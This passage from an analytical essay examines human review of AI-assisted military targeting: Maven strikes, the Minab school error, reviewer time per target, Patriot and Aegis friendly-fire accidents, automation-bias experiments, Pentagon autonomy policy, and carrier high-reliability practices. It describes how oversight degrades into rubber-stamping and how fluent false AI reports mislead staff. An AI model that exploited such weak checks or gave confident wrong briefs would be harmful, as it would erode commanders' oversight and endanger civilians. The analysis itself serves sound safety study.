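Much of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

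Shabibi names other changes that would have had the same effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Without a comparison group, such as a country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive, the analysis cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of these changes. The Pentagon has also kept secret how many strikes used the software.

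Shabibi accepts that these limits make it almost impossible to establish what AI contributed. He also writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply, but the same missing records prevent anyone from showing that Maven increased the harm. The rise in strikes does fit Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Palantir responded that its technology helps protect civilians, but the published summary of its reply contains no figures.

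This analysis used computer vision, which picks out vehicles and people in drone footage, not a language model. Manson reports that the first versions detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. According to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars edition of the article, Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018, when Palantir took over. The software used in Somalia was therefore very different from the platform that Central Command used against Iran.

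One raid in the article shows how a correct detection can still lead to disputed deaths. In October 2019, American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The vehicle was real, but the commander had little time to decide whether the men inside were a threat.

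## Human review as slack between AI advice and the use of force

A person approved the strike on the school in Minab, and other people called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. When members of Congress ask about AI in targeting, the Pentagon usually answers that people decide. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026. Lyngaas (2026) noted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the decision chain AI may be used.

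Human review can provide slack in a chain that otherwise runs very fast, but only if the reviewer can notice an error and stop the strike before the weapon is launched.

### What a useful check needs

A reviewer needs time, evidence from another source, skill, authority to stop the strike, and a default of not firing.

The reviewer needs enough time for the particular check. Captain Rogers had less than four minutes, enough to read an altitude but not to reach air traffic control. The evidence should also come from outside the machine under review. If Maven lists a building as a target and a language model turns the entry into a one-page brief, an officer who compares the brief with the entry has only checked that the model copied it correctly. To check the target, she has to open the image or ask someone with a different sensor.

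A skilled reviewer knows both the target and the tool. She should be able to recognize a school playground from above, and she should know which mistakes the model tends to make. Her authority depends partly on the consequences of refusing. An officer who must justify every refusal, but no approval, will probably learn to approve.

The system's default matters most when the reviewer does nothing. A busy or disconnected reviewer delays the strike if the system waits for approval, but in effect agrees to it if the system goes ahead unless somebody objects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that a person is usually called "in the loop" when the weapon waits for her decision and "on the loop" when she supervises and can intervene.

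An officer who only presses "approve" may have none of the five. Suppose a new target appears on his screen every minute, with a name, coordinates and a recommended bomb. He can formally refuse any of them, but nothing on the screen gives him a reason to, and everyone else in the headquarters is waiting for him to approve.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. If a careful check took 30 minutes, enough to open the images, compare their dates and search public maps for a school or a clinic, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours of work. Finishing them in one day would require about 21 people working at all times, or 42 people on 12-hour shifts.

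| Checking time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | People needed at every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | fewer than 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3 to 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 |

The 30 minutes is an assumption, since nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target. A small shortage of reviewers would also create a backlog. Twenty people would clear 40 targets an hour while nearly 42 arrived, leaving 40 unchecked after a day. The default determines whether those 40 wait or go ahead without review.

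A Georgetown University study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that a team of 20 using Maven did work that had once taken 2,000 staff, The Decoder reported. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the study, also described the corps' goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision and no time for other work. The study compared how much work the two teams did, so it cannot show whether 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

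The corps' officials told GAO that better AI might take them from 55 targets a day to 5,000. If each check takes half an hour, 55 checks a day require just over one person on duty around the clock, while 5,000 require about 104 people.

Planners chose the first day's targets before the war began, and many of those targets, probably including the Minab site, had been on lists for years. Four people could have given all 1,000 targets a half-hour check in the 20 working days before the war. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. At that rate, one person could have checked about 320 targets, while ten could have checked all 1,000 three times. The pace of the first day therefore explains little about why nobody caught the error at Minab. Pace matters much more for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a mobile launcher, which nobody can check a month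 ahead.

The shortest check on record is from Gaza, where Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, according to a 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. His sources said they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the account is right, a single officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. About 100 of them would be mistakes, and checking that the person is male would catch very few.

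### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries had trained operators who could stop a launch, but in the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war the batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. The usual count is 12 engagements, including these three and nine against Iraqi missiles.

On March 23 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture, and the aircraft's IFF, the system that identifies it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery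 crew's training had focused on recognizing threats and included little on false alarms.

A day later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system displayed a false track of an enemy missile. *Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes how a headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to shoot.

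The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles. Even a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Such automation and trust make sense in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft overhead, but in Iraq friendly flights far outnumbered missiles.

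John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews for decades, concluded that the Army had turned operators into monitors of an automatic system without changing how it trained them. People are poor at watching for rare faults in a machine that is nearly always right, and crews who practiced set drills had little chance to learn when to doubt the display. Hawley had also tested an early Patriot interface and recalled, in a passage quoted in *Machine Failing*, that it was so sensitive an insect "could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

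The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had only a minute to decide, no independent view of the sky, and training that gave them few reasons to question the system's classification of the jet as a missile.

### Aegis and Patriot crews

In 2024, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown compared the Patriot community with the Navy's Aegis community, because both run highly automated air defenses that can fire without a human order. The Army leaned toward letting the machine act under human supervision, while the Navy treated automation as an aid to a crew that stayed in charge. Scharre describes how Aegis crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that set which kinds of contact the system may engage, and test them in advance. The captain decides which rules to switch on.

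On an Aegis ship, much of the human judgment happens before the fight. The crew can spend an afternoon discussing a rule about fast, low objects from a certain direction. Patriot crews, by contrast, decided within a minute whether to accept a classification that someone else had programmed.

The comparison explains the Patriot accidents better than it predicts safety on Aegis ships, because a division of labor that guards against a machine's mistakes does not prevent the crew's own. The automatic modes were not involved when the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely.

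An Aegis doctrine statement may be hard to adapt for a language model. It works because it specifies a few measurable things, such as speed and altitude. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that people are proposing trained models for targeting well beyond such limited air-defense settings, including in cities and in ground operations. A model there might judge from tire marks and an intercepted call that an object is probably a launcher, and nobody can write a doctrine statement for that kind of judgment.

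### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is hard to prove after an accident, though it is easy to suspect. Experiments can distinguish it from ordinary error by deliberately giving some participants bad advice.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also mattered.

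The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave under fire. But it suggests that a short introductory course could turn distrust into overconfidence. That is a plausible worry for Maven, whose user numbers doubled in eight months.

In one of two newer experiments with language models, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, while the others scored 85 percent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The sample is small, but the doctors resemble target analysts more than survey participants do,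 because they were professionals working to a deadline with other reference material available.

In early 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Compared with people who worked alone, those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed a wrong answer about four times in five. The effect persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were both paid for correct answers and told how they had done.

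If target reviewers behaved like those participants and 10 of 1,000 recommended targets were wrong, the reviewers would stop two. A check that caught 95 percent of errors, which would make it practical to test a model's reliability, would stop nine or ten. Officers may well do better than the participants, since a target file contains evidence that a puzzle does not and the consequences are graver. They may also do worse on the two-hundredth file of a night shift. Neither experiment can settle how officers would perform, and nobody seems to have published a similar test with real targeting staff and deliberately inserted errors, although the military could run one cheaply on old files.

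In the experiments, people with a correct chatbot also did far better than people alone, so a reviewer who ignored all machine advice would make mistakes that the machine could have prevented. Safety depends on whether people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong, and fluent wrong answers make that difficult.

### When waiting costs lives

In May 1987 the captain of USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and its missiles killed 37 of his sailors. Every American captain in the Gulf a year later knew about the attack. A rule that always favors waiting would have made the Vincennes shootdown less likely, but it would also have made an attack like the one on Stark more likely.

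ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026 on defenses against drones. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and the summary mentions no similar paperwork for approving one. The memo covers approvals to field equipment and leaves the rules for using it in combat unchanged, and drones do kill soldiers while officials deliberate. Even so, it shows how an organization can make refusing a request more work than approving it, without forbidding refusal.

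Defenders of the current arrangement can also point out that review catches errors, as it did with the Chinese ship. Automation might also give people more time for review. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued that well-designed automation in nuclear operations could give leaders longer to decide by processing warnings faster. They were writing mostly about older rule-based software, and they thought machine-learning systems were too easy to fool to do such tasks independently of people. They also warned that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely.

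Whether AI adds or removes slack depends largely on what commanders do with the time it saves. Suppose 20 people work around the clock, which gives them 480 hours of labor a day. Preparing a target file takes two hours by hand and five minutes with software, and a proper check takes half an hour in either case. By hand, the team can prepare and check 192 targets a day. With the software, it can prepare and fully check about 823, more than four times as many. If the commander instead asks for 5,000 a day, 26 times the manual number, the team has 5.76 minutes for each target, which leaves 46 seconds for the check after the five minutes of preparation.

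Scharre told the Washington Post during the Iran war that AI lets the military develop target packages "at machine speed rather than human speed," and that people still need to check the output when lives depend on it, as The Decoder reported. Checking still happens at human speed, so the pressure to save time falls on it. David Leslie, who studies technology ethics at Queen Mary University of London, said officers can feel detached from a strike's consequences when a machine has done the thinking for them.

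An enemy who can fire in minutes sets a real deadline. A planner who wants 1,000 strikes on the first day sets one he can relax, since any single strike can move to the second day. The argument that delay gets people killed is strong for incoming drones and missiles and for a launcher about to fire, but weak for a building that has stood in one place for decades. An organization that treats both kinds of target as equally urgent gives up slack it could have kept without harm.

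Some writers think the solution is to change what people are asked to do. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, starting with an agreement on which judgments must remain human. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command*, finding the popular standard of "meaningful human control" too limiting because it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages each step. They propose a standard based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

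Militaries already trust subordinates this way, and an Aegis captain does something similar when she switches on a tested rule. But mission command depends on mutual trust, and according to the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, that trust depends on competence at the assigned task. A commander trusts a lieutenant because she has trained with him and knows how he behaves. She has much less reason to trust a model, because its behavior can change between versions and its record on one kind of question is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

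### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

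The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. When the Pentagon released the revision, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does require senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. All autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense summary), and the people who authorize or operate them must do so with appropriate care. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets this to mean that, in practice, operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system.

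That reading covers skill and authority, but not how long an operator should have or whether her evidence should come from a second source. "Appropriate" has no formal definition either. According to Just Security, the United States told a UN meeting in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague deliberately, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a ship under missile attack and a planner with a month to spare should not follow the same rule. But under such a flexible standard, an officer with 86 seconds to decide may comply by exercising only as much judgment as that time allows.

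Two other gaps matter for decision chains like Maven's. One is that the directive regulates weapons, so it doesn't cover most advice. The Tomahawks that hit Minab flew to coordinates that people had approved, which makes them ordinary weapons with human-selected targets. They would have been classified the same way if software had proposed the target and an officer had accepted it in five seconds. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software decision chain itself as a weapon system. The directive's requirements for testing and judgment would then apply to a platform like Maven, but somebody would have to separate its targeting functions from the cargo and briefing applications that most of its users probably open.

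A human approval can also be out of date by the time force is used. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval covers searching for each tank. The Minab approval relied on a label that was years out of date.

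Policy can also limit a machine to less than it is able to do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Adding or removing this kind of safeguard takes no engineering work.

### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable." At a Senate hearing on May 19, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was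 not designed to contemplate." Emil Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating," partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Ernst's remark could support either stricter or looser rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared looser ones. He wrote to the Pentagon that a rushed revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, according to his office.

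The Senate Armed Services Committee put the existing standard into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10. The bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment," as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Because a law is harder to change than a directive, a future defense secretary could not drop the phrase on his own authority. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not explain what the human judgment would look like. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

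The 90 days ended on September 3, but the 2023 version was still in force on September 16, when a congressional commission held a hearing on military AI.

### The September hearing

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 16 hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, warned against reducing the human role to an approval button. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights issues but does not write laws.

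The witness list limits the hearing's value as evidence. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Mysyshyn's institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston. No one appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir, so the commission could not ask them how many people checked the targets on February 28 or how long they took. The commission also put on record Abraham's article about Lavender and a New York Times report from August 2026 about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians.

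Without defining "appropriate", Congress could ask for the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the hours they worked. Anyone could then calculate the average time per check. The average would not show whether the reviewers had independent evidence or whether anyone had listened to their objections, but it would distinguish a half-hour check from a 20-second one, which the draft bill's wording does not.

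## Whether aircraft carrier practices work with opaque AI components

Even when a reviewer has enough time and evidence, her organization may thank her or punish her for raising a doubt. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would suggest. Researchers now call these high-reliability organizations, and the best-known example is the flight deck of a US aircraft carrier. If the habits of carrier crews also work with language models, the Pentagon could keep the models and change how its staff work with them.

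### Flight decks in the 1980s

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted Perrow's account of why complex, tightly coupled technology fails, and asked why carriers nevertheless did so well. A senior officer told them to picture San Francisco's airport squeezed onto one short runway that rocks from side to side, with live bombs lying about and a crew of 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft up close.

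Nearly all of a carrier's crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. This turnover slowed learning and often took good ideas off the ship, but it also forced the ship to train people constantly. An officer learned his own job while teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted sailors with long experience in one specialty, moved among the carriers and passed on knowledge that the manuals lacked. Rochlin and colleagues called the manuals "the book of historical errors" because they listed known ways to cause an accident but gave little help in running the ship well. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment to save money, the researchers saw the risks to its crew and equipment rise.

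Sailors also checked one another constantly. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a steel cable attached to an engine below deck, which sailors must set for the aircraft's weight. The cable can tear the hook off if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck if it is too light. Separate teams in different compartments set four such engines by hand. People at two other posts repeated the settings, and up to a dozen listeners followed on the ship's communication circuits. Experienced listeners mainly noticed departures from the routine. By April 1987 USS Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years.

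Rank mattered less during flight operations than the researchers had expected. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt them at once if he saw a danger. His superiors might question his judgment later, but they did not punish him for being wrong and often congratulated him publicly when he was right. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and a superior stepped in only when they could not agree. Perrow had doubted that an organization could combine central and local control. The carriers seem to have managed it by switching between the two, and one staff officer described the different arrangements as "overlays" on the formal hierarchy.

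The 1987 study contains less evidence than its reputation suggests that carriers reward sailors for reporting small mistakes. If someone corrected a wrong engine setting in time, the crew did not have to report it and kept no record. The famous example comes from later work by the organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, about a sailor on USS Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. Aircraft already in the air diverted to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor was commended at a ceremony on the ship.

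### Successful ships in peacetime

The Berkeley group followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise under four captains, through training and across the Pacific to the South China Sea, and Roberts watched the first sea trials of a third. They talked with sailors of all ranks. They described their own exposure as limited, and the operations they described took place in peacetime. They also wrote that a navy at war has to take risks it would refuse in peacetime.

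The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The group picked organizations that seemed to succeed, so it could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Perrow complained of the opposite gap in accident investigations, which rarely look at plants that had the same faults but no accident. Carriers had also suffered disasters not long before the research, including a fire on USS Forrestal that killed 134 men in 1967 and a crash on the deck of USS Nimitz that killed 14 in 1981.

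A carrier can be reliable at one job but not another. Enterprise ran aground off San Diego during the research, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, might have been partly responsible. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, says that the original research covered subunits, such as flight operations, that did not necessarily represent the whole organization.

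Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anesthesia, the sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required it, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. In July 1988, less than a year after the carrier article appeared, the crew of Vincennes, a ship with the Navy's highest readiness ratings, shot down Flight 655.

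The carrier studies show that people can run a complex, tightly coupled operation for years with few serious accidents, but they cannot show which habits kept accidents rare or whether any of those habits would hold up in combat.

### What the practices assume about the equipment

The arresting gear was dangerous but easy to understand. Sailors set its indicators by hand and checked them mechanically, and the gear responded the same way each time to a given setting. The Navy deliberately kept it that way. Operators of advanced radars still logged data with grease pencils, and crews changed a method only after some unit had shown and documented an improvement in the field. Each of the carrier practices depended to some extent on equipment that was predictable and easy to understand.

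| Carrier practice | What it assumes about the equipment | Whether a language model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant training | It behaves the same way long enough for people to learn its habits | Only while one version stays in use |
| Overlapping checks | A wrong result looks wrong to somebody | Often not, because errors read like correct answers |
| Authority moves to whoever knows most | Somebody understands why it did what it did | Nobody fully does, though some people know the target well |
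| Anyone may halt operations | People can see the danger, and stopping is safer than continuing | Yes for many strikes, less so under attack |
| Errors become lasting rules | The lesson still holds next year | Mostly for lessons about data and procedure |

Headquarters that use AI models need to change their training. Carrier crews coped with unfamiliar equipment through gradual practice. No two carriers were quite alike, and on one new ship the deck model that officers used to plan where to park aircraft stood at right angles to the real deck, so the first crew could not arrange the aircraft effectively. But a ship coming out of the yard spent many weeks practicing with individual aircraft, then many more with gradually fuller decks, before deploying. A headquarters could likewise run each new version of an AI model on old files with known answers, then beside a person doing the same work,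 and only then rely on it. That would take far longer than the 30 days that the Pentagon's strategy allows from a model's release to its use.

Carrier crews also learned through repetition. On a busy day sailors made 600 to 1,000 engine settings, so a one-in-1,000 fault would turn up nearly every day. A typical deployment involved 30,000 to 40,000 settings, at least as many as the failure-free trials a tester would need to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. The crew also saw the result of each landing within seconds. Staff who put 30,000 target files through a model would learn much less, because they might not find out what a building had contained until weeks later, if ever.

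**Overlapping checks work for facts that someone can look up.** On the landing circuit, the correct setting followed from the aircraft's type and weight, so any trained listener could recognize a wrong one. Vincennes also had many people on one voice circuit, but they spread the F-14 label because hardly anyone could identify the aircraft independently. Extra listeners can therefore catch a model's mistake in copying a coordinate, repeating a target number or reporting an image's date. They help much less when the model judges that a truck is a launcher, unless one of them has other evidence. The Navy also designed against shared errors by having separate teams set the engines in separate compartments. The teams could all go wrong together only if the tower gave them the wrong instruction, and the tower had its own independent checks.

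Experienced sailors probably can't catch a model's errors at all by noticing that something sounds odd. That practice depends on mistakes sounding different from routine reports, and a chatbot's false report on a ship's cargo can have exactly the same format and tone as a true one. A model may work better as an additional listener. If it wrongly flags a mismatch between two reports, the staff lose a few minutes, provided that false alarms are rare enough for them to keep taking its warnings seriously.

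### Who the expert is

When an aircraft carrier's arresting engine malfunctions, authority can move to the chief who has worked on such engines for 20 years. When a language model labels a truck as a launcher, its developer can explain how the company trained it but usually not why it produced that label. An imagery analyst cannot explain the label either, but she can tell whether the photograph shows a launcher. Moving authority to the expert therefore works for judgments about the target but not for judgments about the model.

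Deference to expertise, which Weick and Sutcliffe listed among the habits of reliable organizations, could also go wrong if staff start to treat the model as the expert. It writes like one on nearly every subject, and nobody in a headquarters can match its range. In the Chinese ship case, officers prepared a boarding based on a report that looked like a specialist's work. Weick and Sutcliffe also listed a reluctance to simplify, but a one-page brief written by a model simplifies the evidence before the commander sees any of it.

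Much of what expert sailors know has never been written down where a model could read it. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks on a carrier and how they fit together, and that the only reliable manual was the working ship. When the Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on Carl Vinson, it found that the system would work as planned only if people entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran. In retrospect, the researchers thought this was nearly impossible without a special effort. A language model is much easier to install because it doesn't require that effort, but it will answer questions about the ship without the knowledge that the chiefs never wrote down.

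### Stopping and remembering

The right to halt operations carries over most easily, because an analyst does not have to understand a model to say that a building looks like a school. A command could let anyone on the targeting staff take a target off the list until someone else has looked at it, and protect those who do so and turn out to be wrong. The protection matters more than the formal right. On the USS Vincennes, an officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged him, but the engagement continued.

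Halting a landing usually does little harm, since the pilot can fly around and try again. Removing a fixed building from the first day's strikes also does little harm. Under missile attack, a mistaken halt can sink the ship, so a crew would need narrower rules for when to halt. The practice of halting also assumes that somebody sees a reason to stop, and people may not see one if they are reading a fluent summary that leaves out the original photograph.

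Lessons about a model can go out of date because the next version may make the opposite mistake, but a rule to compare the dates of all images of a site will still be useful after ten changes of model. A military could keep its own record of errors in the decision chain and save each one as a test file to run on every new version of the model. Analysts would have to report even harmless mistakes that they caught in time. The carriers did not do this for engine settings.

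### Building a reliable organization around a model

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses of AI generally, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization. He wanted designers to build AI systems that monitor their own behavior and the human team's for anomalies and near misses.

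Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, makes a related argument about targeting in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), though he doesn't use the high-reliability label. He treats the software, the people and their routines as one system. The conditions in which soldiers use a model drift away from those in which its developers trained it, and operators begin to use it for jobs that nobody intended. He therefore wants continuous monitoring, feedback from the field to the designers, and thorough training for each specialized role. His example is the Vincennes, whose designers left out a rate-of-climb display that a systems engineer had suggested.

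The example supports Regan's view that many accidents start long before the day they happen. It also shows how hard his remedy is to apply, because somebody had given the right advice and the organization had not acted on it.

In *Army of None*, Scharre doubted that high-reliability methods would make autonomous weapons safe. High-reliability organizations depend on people who notice the unexpected and adapt to it, and a fully autonomous weapon removes those people from the moment of use. His objection is weaker for decision support, where a person still approves the strike, but it applies again if that person has only 20 seconds to decide.

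Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, approaches the question through economics. Current AI automates prediction, which includes filling in missing information, such as what a photograph shows. The value of a prediction depends on good data and on human judgment about how to act on it. In civilian life, institutions supply both through shared standards, stable markets and enforceable agreements. War undermines these institutions. An enemy can also feed the system false data, or fight in places and ways that the training data did not cover. Lindsay reviews eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including clear feedback and a pattern that does not change quickly, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war.

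Lindsay concludes that militaries will need more from their people as they use more AI, and should prepare staff to intervene, adapt and repair. He uses an example from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile defense system. Parnas wrote that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. He thought military software became reliable only through such repairs, and that a missile defense battle of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

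A war that lasts months does leave time for repairs, and since the Minab strike Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to reject a target. But people in the field can repair less of a language model than of the software Parnas described, where programmers could find the faulty line and fix it. A soldier can reword the model's instructions but cannot correct its weights, and changing a few dozen words can shift its behavior in ways the soldier did not intend.

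Some of Lindsay's expectations already look dated. He thought the best uses of AI would be in logistics, administration and other bureaucratic work, which fits the transport command's small applications. He also told readers to prepare for disappointment. Three years later, American staff used a language model to help prepare strikes on a very large scale. This shows that the tools were useful for speed, but not how accurate they were.

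### Secrecy, blame and missing feedback

Sagan, who compared the high-reliability view with Perrow's in his study of the US nuclear force, doubted that dangerous organizations learn as well as the Berkeley group hoped. The causes of a near miss are usually disputable, and officials tend to choose the version that protects their reputation. Subordinates who expect blame leave things out of their reports. Secrecy can keep one unit from hearing what another has learned.

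The Pentagon has not released its report on the Minab strike. It may have passed on the lessons internally, and it has legitimate reasons to protect intelligence sources. But other analysts who rely on old databases cannot learn from a report they have not seen.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because aircraft carriers also have plenty of secrets and a steep hierarchy. Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, offers another part of the explanation in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. His Lawfare article responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly because institutions are cautious. They made an exception for the military, and Sullivan explains why he thinks they were right to.

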